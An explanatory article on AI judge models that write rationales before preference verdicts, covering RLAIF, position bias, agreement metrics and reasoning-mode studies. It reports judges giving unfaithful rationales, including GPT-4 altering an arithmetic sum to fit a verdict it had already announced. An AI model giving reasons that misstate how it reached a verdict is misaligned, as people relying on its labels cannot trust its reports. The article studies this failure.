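# Chain-of-Thought Rationales Before Verdicts in AI Preference Labeling

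## What an AI preference label is and where a rationale fits

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a rater prefers. Developers of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, collect these labels in large numbers to train models and to find out which of two models gives better answers. The raters used to be people, but since about 2022 developers have increasingly used other language models, which are faster and much cheaper. These are called judge models, or judges.

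A judge can return only a verdict, or it can first write a discussion of the two responses, called a rationale. Asking for a rationale takes about one extra sentence in the prompt. Language models solve many arithmetic and logic problems better when they write out the steps, and judges may likewise give better verdicts after writing a rationale. Experiments have produced mixed results on whether those verdicts also come closer to the choices of human raters.

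### From two summaries to a label

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), a Google study of AI labeling, gives an example of two summaries of a Reddit post that a rater must compare. The post says that two newly adopted kittens caught a parasite in the adoption agency's foster home. The agency had a disclaimer about vet bills, but the writer thinks it should refund the adoption fee. Summary 1 mentions the disclaimer, adds that the kittens were diagnosed with Giardia two days later, and asks how to get the fee back. Summary 2 is much shorter and says that the kittens have a parasite and the owner wants to know about reimbursement. Lee and colleagues regard the Giardia detail as invented, so the rater has to choose between a summary that covers more and one that avoids a made-up fact.

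To get a label from a judge, Lee and colleagues give it a prompt with instructions, the post and both summaries, ending in the words "Preferred Summary=". The natural next token (the small unit of text in which a model reads and writes) is then "1" or "2". A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, so the researchers can read off the log-probabilities of "1" and "2", written ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ here, and rescale them to sum to one:

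$$p_1 = \frac{e^{\ell_1}}{e^{\ell_1} + e^{\ell_2}}, \qquad p_2 = 1 - p_1$$

The pair (p₁, p₂) is the judgment distribution. A soft label stores both probabilities, for instance 0.6 and 0.4, while a hard label records only which option has the higher probability.

Nearly every experiment has to deal with position bias, where the order of the responses in the prompt affects the judge's preference. For example, a judge might give Summary 1 a probability of 0.75 when it appears first and 0.45 when it appears second. The bias can be severe. Lee and colleagues found that the largest judge they tested, PaLM 2 L, favored the same position in both orders for 18% of pairs, and the smallest, PaLM 2 XS, did so for 56%. The usual remedy is order swapping, which means judging each pair twice with the responses in opposite order and combining the results. Lee and colleagues average the two distributions,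 which would give Summary 1 a probability of 0.60 in the example above.

Other researchers combine the two runs differently. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) declare a tie when the two verdicts conflict. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) count a conflict as an error. Under the JudgeBench rule, a judge that chose at random on every run would score 25% instead of 50%, so scores from different studies are not always comparable.

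The judging described so far is pairwise, meaning the judge reads both responses at once. In pointwise judging, the judge scores each response separately, say from 1 to 10, and the higher score wins. Pointwise judging takes fewer judgments when there are many systems to compare. Six chatbots need six scores per question, but fifteen pairwise comparisons. Zheng and colleagues warn that pointwise judging can miss small differences, and it produced more ties in their tests. But when neither OpenAI's GPT-4 nor the human experts called a tie, GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 85% of first-turn comparisons with either method.

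The finished labels have two main uses. One is ranking: count how often each system wins and order the systems by win rate. The other is training a reward model, a model that reads a prompt and a response and returns a score r. For a soft label that gives Summary 1 the probability p, training minimizes

$$L = -\,p \log \sigma(r_1 - r_2) - (1-p)\log \sigma(r_2 - r_1)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. With p = 0.6 the loss is lowest when the score gap r₁ − r₂ is about 0.4. With a hard label (p = 1) the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the reward model learns to treat a near-toss-up as a clear win. A second model then learns by reinforcement to write responses that earn high scores. When the labels come from people, this process is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). When they come from a judge, it is reinforcement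 learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

### Four output formats

Chain-of-thought prompting means asking a model to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. A judge prompted this way produces one of four formats that researchers compare. The wording in the table is illustrative.

| Format | What the judge writes about the kitten summaries |
|---|---|
| Label-only | "1" |
| Rationale-first | "Summary 1 includes the disclaimer and the question about the fee. Summary 2 leaves out the disclaimer. Preferred summary: 1" |
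| Verdict-first | "Preferred summary: 1. It includes the disclaimer, which Summary 2 leaves out." |
| Reasoning mode | A long working text that goes back to the post, checks whether it names the parasite and perhaps reverses an early opinion, followed by a short visible answer: "1" |

The order matters because a language model writes from left to right, and each token depends on the text before it. The rationale can therefore affect the verdict in the rationale-first format, but not in the verdict-first format, where the verdict is already written when the rationale begins. Even a rationale that comes first may have little to do with the choice, however. A judge could lean towards Summary 1 because it is longer and then write a paragraph about coverage. A rationale is faithful if it states the considerations that actually determined the verdict, and a reader can't tell whether it does from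 the rationale alone.

Reasoning mode differs from the rationale-first format in that the model learned in training to produce the long working text, which the user can switch off on some models. The two can also occur together, as when Tan and colleagues tested reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1-preview with a prompt that already asked for a reference answer and a written analysis before the verdict. A high score in that set-up does not show how much came from the trained reasoning and how much from the requested analysis.

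The term "chain-of-thought" covers different things in different papers. Lee and colleagues use it for prompts that ask for a rationale before the label, as opposed to the label alone. The standard prompt of Zheng and colleagues already asks for a short explanation before the verdict. Their "chain-of-thought" prompt, which they tried on mathematics questions, adds an instruction to solve the problem independently first. Both prompts ask for a rationale, so comparing them measures the value of solving the problem first. The "Vanilla" judge in JudgeBench is truly label-only, since it names its preferred response and is not required to explain the choice.

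### Agreement, and why 100% is not the target

The standard measure of a judge is agreement: the share of comparisons on which its label matches the human label. Lee and colleagues first turn each soft label into its more probable choice and then count matches. For D comparisons, with hᵢ as the human choice on comparison i,

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} \mathbb{1}\left[\arg\max_j\, p_{i,j} = h_i\right]$$

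The bracket equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If the human rater chose Summary 1 for the kitten post, a judge's label of (0.6, 0.4) counts as a match, and so does (0.99, 0.01). Agreement therefore doesn't change when a rationale makes the judge more confident without changing its choices.

Human raters disagree with each other, so a judge cannot agree with all of them. Zheng and colleagues built MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, and had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare the answers of six chatbots. On first-turn answers, two raters agreed 81% of the time when neither called a tie. With ties included, they agreed 63% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice among three options. The second-turn figures were 82% and 67%.

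For the Reddit summaries, Lee and colleagues cite human agreement of 73 to 77%. The estimate comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which collected the human labels, and it measures how often hired labelers agreed with the project's researchers rather than with each other. The two groups agreed on about 73% of comparisons. On a subset with enough shared ratings, taking the most common vote of three labelers raised agreement from 72% to 77%. The researchers agreed among themselves on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. Where they discussed the comparisons, agreement reached about 95%, which suggests that some of the disagreement came from oversights that a second look could correct.

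Another part is a difference in priorities. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked seven people to compare responses overall and on single qualities. In one case, a user asks for a reminder in 30 minutes. One response explains its limitations, while the other promises the reminder. All seven raters agreed on which response was more open about its limitations and which was more direct, but they split three to four on which was better. Over 23 cases, agreement was 92.3% on the single qualities and 62.1% on which response was better overall. The researchers had picked nearly all of these cases because AI judges disagreed on them, so 62.1% is not a typical rate. The cases still show a limit of rationales. A rationale may help a judge notice that Summary 1 names a parasite the post does not, but the judge cannot learn from it how much a particular group of raters minds.

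A judge can agree with people more often than people agree with each other. Zheng and colleagues give the example of three people who vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs agrees, but a judge that answers A matches two of the three people. More generally, if each rater independently sides with the majority view 90% of the time, two raters agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of comparisons, while a judge that always gives the majority view matches a single rater on 90%. In the MT-Bench votes, the majority similarly matched individual raters on 90% of non-tied first-turn comparisons, which Zheng and colleagues treat as the upper bound for a judge. So GPT-4's 85% agreement with people, though higher than the 81% between people, does not make it a better judge of quality than they are.

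The comparison sets also have to match. Lee and colleagues tested their judges only on summaries that the human rater had judged with high confidence. Those comparisons are probably easier than the ones behind the human figure of 73 to 77%, so their best judge's 78% is less impressive than it looks.

### Labels that record taste and labels that record correctness

MT-Bench and the Reddit summaries are preference-labeled test sets, where each label records which response a person chose. In a correctness-labeled test set, the label marks the correct response, regardless of which one people might have chosen.

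JudgeBench contains 350 pairs of responses, each pairing a correct response with an incorrect one. To build it, Tan and colleagues took hard questions with known answers in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o answer each one several times. They checked the responses and kept the questions that had produced at least one correct and one incorrect response. Because one model wrote both responses in a pair, style gives little indication of which is correct. Tan and colleagues avoided crowd votes because people short of time may favor a longer or more plausible answer over the correct one.

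Much of RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, works on the same principle. According to *RewardBench* (2024), a good reward model should choose the verified better answer 100% of the time. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) lists the benchmark's contents: correct code against buggy code, requests that a model should or should not refuse, adversarial tests of instruction following, and chat pairs with hand-checked preference labels. The 100% target is reasonable here. For *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), three annotators judged each of the 50 items that the best models most often got wrong, and their majority vote matched the official label 98% of the time. Chance levels vary between benchmarks. *RewardBench 2* (2025) mostly asks for the one correct response among four, so random choice scores 25%.

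A gain on correctness-labeled comparisons does not establish a gain on preference-labeled ones. Cao and colleagues ran 21 judges on 17 test sets of both types, and the results for Google's Gemma-3-27B and the much larger and newer Kimi-K3 illustrate this.

| Test set | What the label records | Gemma-3-27B | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | Correct answer | 66.9% | 93.5% |
| Reddit summaries | Human preference | 58.5% | 72.9% |
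| Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues | Human preference | 63.8% | 64.2% |
| Arena-Expert | Human preference | 63.0% | 59.0% |

Kimi-K3 leads the other judge by 27 points on JudgeBench and is clearly better on summaries. The two are level on the dialogues, and Kimi-K3 is four points behind on Arena-Expert, a set of human votes between chatbot answers. The Arena-Expert test has 449 comparisons, so the four-point gap may be chance, but there is no sign of the large lead from JudgeBench. The table is not a test of rationales, because the judges differ in many ways besides reasoning. It does show that a judge's JudgeBench score can be a poor guide to how well it agrees with human taste.

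The division is not clean. Cao and colleagues caution that RewardBench mixes several kinds of task and that people often prefer a response because it is correct. Two of the eleven sets in their preference-labeled group, UltraFeedback and Nectar, have labels from AI models, so a high score on those sets shows agreement with another AI judge rather than with people.

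## The two-step procedure of rationale, then label

To get a label from a judge that writes a rationale, Lee and colleagues call the model twice. The judge first explains which response is better, then receives its own explanation in a second prompt and gives a label. The second prompt ends with the same words as the label-only prompt, so the researchers can read the probabilities of "1" and "2" the same way in both formats and compare them directly.

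### The steps

For the kitten summaries, the procedure runs as follows.

1. The researchers assemble a prompt from the instructions, the post and the two summaries. In place of "Preferred Summary=", they ask the judge to consider the coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality of each summary and to explain which is better.
2. The judge writes its explanation by greedy decoding, which means taking the most probable token at every step. The text can run to 512 tokens, but the average for summaries was only 61, or three or four short sentences.
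3. The researchers append the explanation to the prompt, add "Preferred Summary=" and read off the probabilities of "1" and "2".
4. They swap the two summaries, repeat the first three steps with a fresh explanation, and average the two results.

For a post x and summaries A and B, the final probability that A is better is

$$p_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[P(\text{"1"} \mid x, A, B, c) + P(\text{"2"} \mid x, B, A, c')\Big]$$

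where c is the rationale that the judge wrote with A in first place and c′ the one it wrote with B in first place. The averaging matters here because a rationale does not remove position bias. The 18% of pairs on which PaLM 2 L favored the same position in both orders come from this very procedure: the judge argued for one summary and then, after the swap, for the other. If the two runs give A probabilities of 0.97 and 0.05, the average is 0.51, and the label depends on which run was slightly more confident.

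The instructions come in a short and a detailed version. The short one tells the judge that it is an expert rater and asks which summary is better. The detailed one resembles the guidelines that human raters get and defines each quality. For instance, a summary has poor coverage if someone who read only the summary would miss several important pieces of information. The researchers can also put worked examples, with or without rationales, before the pair of summaries.

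In practice the judge may not do much reasoning before it picks a winner. In its rationale for the kitten post, it first says that Summary 1 is better, then calls that summary coherent, accurate and good in coverage, without mentioning the apparently invented Giardia diagnosis. Another rationale in the appendix concerns a post by someone who fears losing a girlfriend when she starts college. The judge again begins with the verdict, and it faults Summary 1 for a claim the summary does not make, that the girlfriend has graduated. Because both rationales opened with the verdict, the second call had little left to decide. Two examples cannot show how common this is, but they do show that the judge can start with a verdict even when the prompt asks for the rationale first.

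When the prompt includes a worked example, the judge copies its format. It scores each summary out of ten on each of the four qualities, gives a reason for every score, and states its preference only at the end. This rationale is more orderly, but agreement on summaries was 77.4%, slightly below the 78.0% the judge reached with the same detailed instructions and no example.

### Agreement with and without a rationale

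Lee and colleagues tested these prompts on 3,000 to 4,000 comparisons each for summarization, helpfulness in dialogue and harmlessness in dialogue. Each cell below shows the percentage of comparisons on which PaLM 2 L agreed with the human label, first when it gave only a label and then when it wrote a rationale before the label.

| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
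| Short instructions, no examples | 76.1 → 77.5 | 67.8 → 69.1 | 69.4 → 70.6 |
| Detailed instructions, no examples | 77.4 → 78.0 | 67.6 → 67.8 | 70.1 → 70.1 |
| Detailed instructions, one example | 76.2 → 77.4 | 67.6 → 67.4 | 71.5 → 69.9 |
| Detailed instructions, two examples | 76.3 → 76.8 | 67.3 → 67.4 | 71.6 → 69.2 |

With short instructions and no examples, a rationale added between 1.2 and 1.4 points on every task. The researchers give no margins of error, but the role of chance can be roughly estimated. On 3,500 comparisons, 1.4 points are 49 extra matches, which is the number of verdicts the rationale corrected minus the number it spoiled. If the rationale changed 350 verdicts, chance would typically shift that difference by about 19 (the square root of 350), and a gain of 49 would be hard to explain by luck. If it changed 700, the typical shift would be about 26 and the gain would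 be borderline. Lee and colleagues do not say how many verdicts changed, but the similar gains on three separate tasks make luck less likely.

The rationale adds much less when the instructions are detailed. On summaries, the gain falls to 0.6 points, or 21 matches, which could easily be chance. The detailed instructions and the rationale seem to help in partly the same way, since each alone raises agreement on summaries from 76.1% to about 77.5%, and together they reach only 78.0%. One possible reason is that the request for a rationale itself names coherence, accuracy and coverage. A judge with short instructions may therefore benefit from learning what to look for, whether or not writing the rationale also helps.

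The best prompt for harmlessness did not ask for a rationale. It used short instructions and two worked examples, and the judge agreed with people 72.1% of the time, 2.7 points more than without the examples. Lee and colleagues did not test that prompt with a rationale added. When they added one to the prompt with detailed instructions and two examples, agreement fell by 2.4 points, or about 84 matches, a larger change than any of the gains in the table.

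The wording of the harmlessness prompt may explain why examples helped so much on that task but not on the other two. The instruction is to choose the more harmful response, but the prompt ends in "Preferred Response=", and a judge could reasonably take "preferred" to mean the safer one. The examples clear this up. In one of them, the "preferred" response explains how to embezzle money.

The paper's introduction describes the benefit of rationales as consistent, but the table shows a consistent benefit only for summaries. When labeling the data for their main training experiments, the researchers used rationales only for summaries and helpfulness. For harmlessness, they used the label-only prompt with two examples.

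The summary comparisons included only confident human choices, those scored 1, 2, 8 or 9 on a nine-point scale, so the experiment also does not show what a rationale does on close calls between summaries. It might help more there, because raters and judges both overlook things in close comparisons, or less, because many close calls depend on taste. The dialogue comparisons had no such filter, which may partly explain why agreement on them is lower.

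The choice of judge affected agreement far more than the rationale did. With the same kind of prompt, agreement on summaries was 62.7% for the smallest PaLM 2 model, 73.8% for the middle one and 78.0% for the largest. Lee and colleagues compared labeling with and without a rationale only on the largest model, so their results do not show whether a rationale helps a weaker judge.

### The precedent in Constitutional AI

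Rationales were part of RLAIF from the start. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic trained an assistant to be harmless without any human labels for harm. For each comparison, their judge reads a conversation, two possible responses and one of 16 written principles, drawn at random. Under one principle, the judge picks the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give.

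In the label-only version, the judge is a pretrained model, which has only learned to predict text. It receives a multiple-choice question ending in "The answer is:", and the researchers read the probabilities it assigns to options (A) and (B). For the rationale version, they switched to a model already trained on human feedback to be a helpful assistant, because such a model usually writes better reasoning. They also rewrote the question as a conversation, put several examples with handwritten reasoning before it, and started the judge's reply with "Let's think step-by-step". The labels from the two versions therefore come from different judges as well as different formats. The rationales also pushed the label probabilities close to 0 or 1, so the researchers limited how extreme they could be.

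To test whether a model could do this job, Bai and colleagues ran models of several sizes on 438 comparisons. They had written 221 for earlier work, and models could by then pick the better response in well over 90% of those. They added 217 harder ones, most of them about subtle harms. Rationales improved accuracy significantly for the larger models, and averaging over five sampled rationales improved it slightly more. The researchers plot the accuracies without giving numbers, so the gain cannot be compared exactly with the one or two points in Lee and colleagues' table. With rationales, the largest models, at 52 billion parameters, approached the accuracy of reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. Bai and colleagues expected still larger models to match that accuracy.

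In a second test, models had to distinguish harmful from ethical behavior by an assistant in 254 conversations, and rationales and worked examples again raised accuracy. Like the confident summary comparisons, these were clear cases, because the researchers had kept only conversations that a crowdworker and an independent reviewer placed at the same extreme of the harm scale.

The improvement in harm judgments seems to conflict with the drop that Lee and colleagues saw on harmlessness. Differences in the human labels may explain some of this. Bai and colleagues wrote and ranked their 438 comparisons themselves, and some are meant to favor a harmless and helpful reply over an evasive one. Lee and colleagues took their harmlessness labels from an older Anthropic dataset, whose crowdworkers had simply chosen the less harmful response. Bai and colleagues suspect that the instructions for that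 dataset led workers to favor evasive replies. If reasoning first makes a judge model more likely to reject evasive replies, its accuracy would rise on the first set and its agreement with the labels would fall on the second. Neither paper tests this explanation.

### Later users of the procedure

Other researchers adopted the idea, often in a shorter form. In *HRLAIF*, a study from the Chinese company Tencent, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) use a single call to OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, in which the model writes a comprehensive explanation and then scores each response from 1 to 10. They repeat the call with the responses swapped and average the scores. Because the scores are part of the model's text, this method needs no access to token probabilities.

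Human evaluators then checked 500 pairs in each of the main prompt categories. Excluding ties, the labels were right for 78% of pairs on open questions, 56% on mathematics and 48% on multiple-choice questions. Guessing would give about 50%. Li and colleagues say that asking the judge to think first makes it a better labeler, but they report no label-only accuracy for comparison. Their figures show that an explanation was not enough to make this judge useful on problems with a right answer. The judge could not solve some of the problems itself. It also struggled to complete the sequence of finding the answer, checking both responses against it and scoring them, and tended to reward detail and style instead.

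Supplying the known answers greatly raised the judge's accuracy, to 80% on mathematics and 82% on multiple-choice questions. The judge still wrote out its reasoning for the mathematics problems, but now had the correct answer for comparison. People preferred the responses of a model trained on the weaker labels to those of its predecessor, with a win ratio of 58%, but they judged fewer of its responses satisfactory (58% instead of 63%). That decline is uncertain because it amounts to only 11 responses on a test of 240 prompts.

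Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum-RLAIF*, kept the original two calls and reused Lee and colleagues' prompts with a newer judge, Meta's LLaMA-3.3-70B. They ask for a rationale on harmlessness too, the task for which Lee and colleagues had chosen label-only, though their prompt asks for the more harmless response. They trained reward models on these labels and compared them with reward models trained on labels made in the manner of Constitutional AI. For reward models built on LLaMA-3-8B, the two-step labels gave much better agreement with human choices:

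| Labeling method | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI principles | 57% | 62% | 70% |
| Two-step rationale and label | 71% | 76% | 82% |

The gains of 12 to 14 points are far larger than any in Lee and colleagues' table, but they cannot all be attributed to the rationale because the two methods differ in other ways too. The first labels according to randomly chosen principles, while the second uses fixed instructions and order swapping as well as a rationale.

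Lin and colleagues also reduced the number of rationales they needed. For three quarters of their training pairs, they prompted a model to write a deliberately good or bad response, so they knew the likely winner in advance. The judge labeled only the remaining quarter, which were pairs of ordinary responses that differed less clearly. A LLaMA-3-8B reward model trained on this mixture, from the easiest pairs to the hardest, reached 77%, 81% and 89% on the three tasks, higher than when all the pairs had two-step labels.

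They also tested the two-step judge on less certain human choices, using 500 summary comparisons at each of four confidence scores, and found lower agreement at lower scores. However, they read the nine-point scale as running from unsure to sure, whereas Lee and colleagues count both ends as sure. Because of this conflict, the result does not establish how the procedure performs on close calls.

Some labeling pipelines in 2026 still generate a rationale, though not always in two calls or for two responses at once. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a Japanese language model, includes the prompts used to create its data for direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. For most of that data, the judge receives one response at a time, writes a brief justification in Japanese and then gives a rating from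 1 to 10. Because each prompt contains only one response, there is no need to swap the order of responses. The judge also receives the reasoning that the model being judged produced before its response, with instructions to check it for errors and contradictions but not to penalize short reasoning.

A published prompt doesn't always make clear whether the judge gives reasons. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) evaluates responses with a prompt adapted from Tulu 3, an open recipe for training language models. The general instructions ask for a rating and a rationale for each text, but the output template includes a line for the rationale only when the judge must also choose from a numbered list of types. The judge must follow the template exactly, so it probably rates some qualities without giving a rationale.

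Other developers now train the judge to produce the reasoning instead of relying on the prompt. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), the first training stage teaches a judge to imitate both the thinking text and the final labels of another model, the reference judge.

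## Comparisons in which an answer can be checked

In Lee and colleagues' tests on summaries and dialogues, a rationale moved agreement by a point or two. There is more to gain when one response is right and the other wrong, because the judge may have to work something out before it can tell them apart. Suppose a cyclist rides 60 km at 30 km/h and returns along the same road at 20 km/h, and the user asks for the average speed over the whole trip. The judge has to compare two responses:

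- Response 1: "The cyclist covers the same distance in each direction, so both speeds count equally. The average is therefore (30 + 20) ÷ 2 = 25 km/h."
- Response 2: "24 km/h."

Response 2 is correct. The ride out takes two hours and the ride back takes three, so the cyclist covers 120 km in five hours. Response 1 reads better and its arithmetic is fine, but it is wrong to average the two speeds because the cyclist spends more time at the slower one.

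A label-only judge has to get from the prompt to "1" or "2" using the limited computation a language model does for a single token. The two travel times, their sum and the final division each depend on the step before, and the judge cannot write any of them down. If it fails to work them out internally, it can still favor Response 1 because that response includes an explanation and Response 2 does not. It might then give Response 1 a probability of 0.7 in both orders, so order swapping would not reveal the mistake.

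A judge that solves the problem first writes "60 ÷ 30 = 2 hours" and "60 ÷ 20 = 3 hours", and can use both results in the next step. It has written "24 km/h" before it reaches the verdict, so it only needs to check which response gives that number. This works because the text contains a solution. A judge that only discusses the two responses could praise the clear steps in Response 1 and choose it without calculating a travel time.

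### Solving the problem before judging

Zheng and colleagues tested this difference on 10 mathematics questions. GPT-4 compared answers from two early chatbots, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, in both orders, for a total of 20 judgments per prompt. A judgment counted as a failure if GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct.

| Prompt | What GPT-4 has to do before the verdict | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Compare the two answers and explain briefly | 14 of 20 |
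| Solve-first | Solve the problem, then compare both answers with its solution | 6 of 20 |
| Reference-guided | Compare both answers with a solution it wrote in a separate call | 3 of 20 |

Solving the problem worked much better than only discussing the answers, though none of the three prompts asked for a label alone. The sample is also very small, and the two orders of each question are not independent. The drop from 14 failures to 6 must involve at least four of the 10 questions, but the drop from 6 to 3 could come from just two.

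In one failure with the default prompt, GPT-4 judged two chatbots' answers to a problem about a shopper who buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. One chatbot gave the total as $115 and the other as $295. GPT-4 first declared the second answer correct, then worked out subtotals of $100, $90 and $90 and added them up to $295. The right total is $280, which GPT-4 gave when Zheng and colleagues asked it the question separately. As with the kitten summaries, the judge announced its verdict before doing the work, and here it changed the sum to match its verdict.

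The solve-first prompt did not always prevent this. Another problem was to count the integers that satisfy |x + 5| < 10. One chatbot gave the correct answer, 19, without showing any work. The other correctly found that the integers run from −14 to 4 but counted 20 of them. GPT-4 could reach 19 on its own and was instructed to solve the problem independently, but it reproduced the second chatbot's solution, including the miscount, and marked the correct answer wrong.

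This probably happens because the solve-first prompt shows the judge both answers before it starts. A worked solution to the same problem strongly influences what the judge writes next, and copying the first step makes it more likely to copy the second. The solution remains in the prompt even if the judge is told to work independently. A persuasive solution can also mislead a judge that is only asked whether an answer is right. According to *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), weak judges often overrate incorrect answers that come with fluent reasoning. Strong judges are more selective, but high-quality misleading reasoning can still fool them. In the cyclist example, the fluency of Response 1 may therefore persuade a label-only judge, while a solve-first judge may copy its wrong method.

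Reference-guided judging addresses the copying by using two calls. In the first, the judge sees only the question and writes a solution. In the second, it sees the question, that solution and both responses. One solution can be reused for every pair of responses to the same question, so the extra computation can be small. The method relies on the judge being able to solve the problem, since a wrong reference would steer it towards a wrong response. When the correct answer is already known, it is safer to supply that answer, as Li and colleagues did.

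Order swapping is a poor substitute for either method. In Zheng and colleagues' tests of position bias, the verdict stayed the same after a swap for 86% of mathematics questions and 42% of writing questions. They note that judges are more confident on mathematics and coding even when wrong.

### Reasoning mode on and off

Models with a reasoning mode tend to solve the problem without being told to. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps by running three open Qwen3 models (1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters) as judges with the mode on and off. They used JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2. Because each model is compared with itself, differences in size or training cannot explain the results.

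The prompt was nearly the same in both modes and came almost word for word from Zheng and colleagues' default prompt. It asks for an explanation before the verdict, and for a "short" one when reasoning mode is off. The judge without reasoning mode is therefore a rationale-first judge, and the experiment shows what a long working text adds to a brief explanation. Zhang and colleagues report these overall accuracies:

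| Judge | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.0% | 78.4% | 28% |
| Qwen3-4B | 82.0% | 86.5% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.2% | 87.9% | 32% |

The smallest model gained the most percentage points, but it also had the most errors to correct. Reasoning mode removed between a quarter and a third of the errors at every model size.

Zhang and colleagues found that reasoning mode improved accuracy most in mathematics and coding, where it also used the fewest extra tokens per point gained. On safety and knowledge questions, it helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy. The average gain on a benchmark therefore depends heavily on its mix of questions. In the version of JudgeBench they used, 308 of the 620 pairs are knowledge questions and only 163 are mathematics or coding. Mathematics and coding make up almost half of RewardBench's 2,985 pairs. RewardBench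 2 has no coding category, and mathematics makes up about a tenth of it.

To find out why, the researchers read individual judgments and identified three patterns.

Reasoning helps when the judge has to check an answer. One JudgeBench item requires counting how many times 7 divides the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 50. Each of the seven multiples of 7 contributes one factor, and 49 contributes a second, so the answer is 7 + 1 = 8. With reasoning off, the judge chose the response with the more detailed explanation, which miscounted the factors of 7 in 49. With reasoning on, it did the calculation, found the mistake and chose the other response.

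Reasoning is redundant when the difference between two responses is obvious. In one comparison, two responses explained why Mars looks red, one by iron oxide and the other by copper oxide. The judge chose iron oxide both with and without a rationale, because the rationale only repeated a fact the model had already learned.

**Reasoning can make a verdict worse when it brings in irrelevant considerations.** A medical question in JudgeBench has several answer options, including one about testing a patient's sense of vibration with a tuning fork. With reasoning off, the judge chose the correct response, partly because that response was more detailed and settled on a single option, as the user had asked. With reasoning on, it decided that the question was mainly about vibration and that the tuning-fork option must be right, and chose the wrong response.

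Zhang and colleagues think the judge in the last case widened the scope of the evaluation too far. It also seems to have lacked the relevant knowledge. It settled on the wrong answer and then marked the responses against it, just as a solve-first judge would with a faulty solution. That would help explain the weak results on knowledge questions, since writing down the steps can help a judge work out a travel time but not a medical fact it never learned. The non-reasoning judge's success in this case was partly luck, because a preference for detail had led it to the wrong response in the mathematics example.

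The researchers also compared two 8-billion-parameter judges from the Llama family. The ordinary version was right 67.3% of the time, and a version trained to reason was right 79.9% of the time. This gain of almost 13 points is harder to interpret because the second model had extra training on reasoning and also wrote more working. Zhang and colleagues used their findings to build a router, a small model that selects the comparisons that need reasoning mode.

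Two earlier studies had similar results. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) also compared Qwen3 judges with and without reasoning. Better prompts improved the judges without reasoning, but they still scored lower than the judges with it. On a multilingual version of RewardBench, reasoning raised the average score from 75.6 to 84.5. *Multi-Crit* (2025) tested judges that can read images as well as text. Reasoning improved their judgments more on problems with a verifiable answer than on open-ended tasks. It clearly helped models with 8 billion parameters but did little for larger ones.

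### Legal questions with a reference answer

The gains were much smaller in law, where many questions have a definite answer but the AI judge often cannot calculate it. *LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,331 pairs of responses to Chinese legal tasks, which range from reciting a statute to predicting a prison sentence or drafting an indictment. Each task has a reference answer and a scoring guide that legal annotators based partly on that answer. A program or an AI model scored the responses, and the researchers kept a pair only if a human annotator agreed about which response was better.

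Five judges ran with reasoning on and off, both times with a prompt that asks for a short explanation. Several judges were also tested with the reference answer in the prompt. The table shows accuracy averaged over both response orders, and a dash marks a test that was not run.

| Judge | Reasoning off → on | Reference hidden → shown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.2% → 86.9% | 86.9% → 91.8% |
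| GPT-5.2 | – | 80.5% → 88.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.3% → 83.0% | – |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.0% → 77.8% | 77.8% → 86.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.6% → 75.7% | 75.7% → 82.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.1% → 74.9% | – |

Huang and colleagues conclude that reasoning usually improves performance. Four of the five judges improved, but Claude Opus 4.7 judged only about nine more pairs correctly out of 1,331. If reasoning changed 100 of its verdicts, chance alone would typically change the number it got right by 10. Only Qwen3-4B's gain, about 23 pairs, is clearly larger than 10 pairs, and Qwen3-8B lost about 12. On Zhang and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B had gained 4.5 and 5.7 points.

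The reference answer, by contrast, raised accuracy by between five and eight percentage points for the judges in the table. The gain was largest on decision-prediction tasks, where GPT-5.2 rose from 78.9% to 93.9%. Nearly half of those pairs ask for the length of a prison sentence, and the scoring deducts a point for every month of error. A judge can reason at length about a case without arriving at the exact number of months the court imposed, but it can easily read that number in a reference answer. On drafting tasks, which have no single correct text, the reference lowered the accuracy of two other judges, GPT-4o and Kimi-K2.5.

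Some of the improvement comes from how the benchmark was made. The annotators used the reference answers when they wrote the scoring guides, so a judge given the reference has information that helped determine the labels. This may be why Claude Opus 4.7 reached 91.8%, while two people who independently checked the same pairs agreed on only about 84%, not counting ties.

Huang and colleagues also asked the judges to write their own scoring guide, rather than a solution, before comparing the responses. Four judges' scores rose or fell by about one point or less, but Kimi-K2.5's fell from 80.7% to 71.8%. The researchers suggest that the guides were too generic, listing points such as clarity and completeness instead of the legal issue that decided the comparison.

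### Stronger judges and levels of effort

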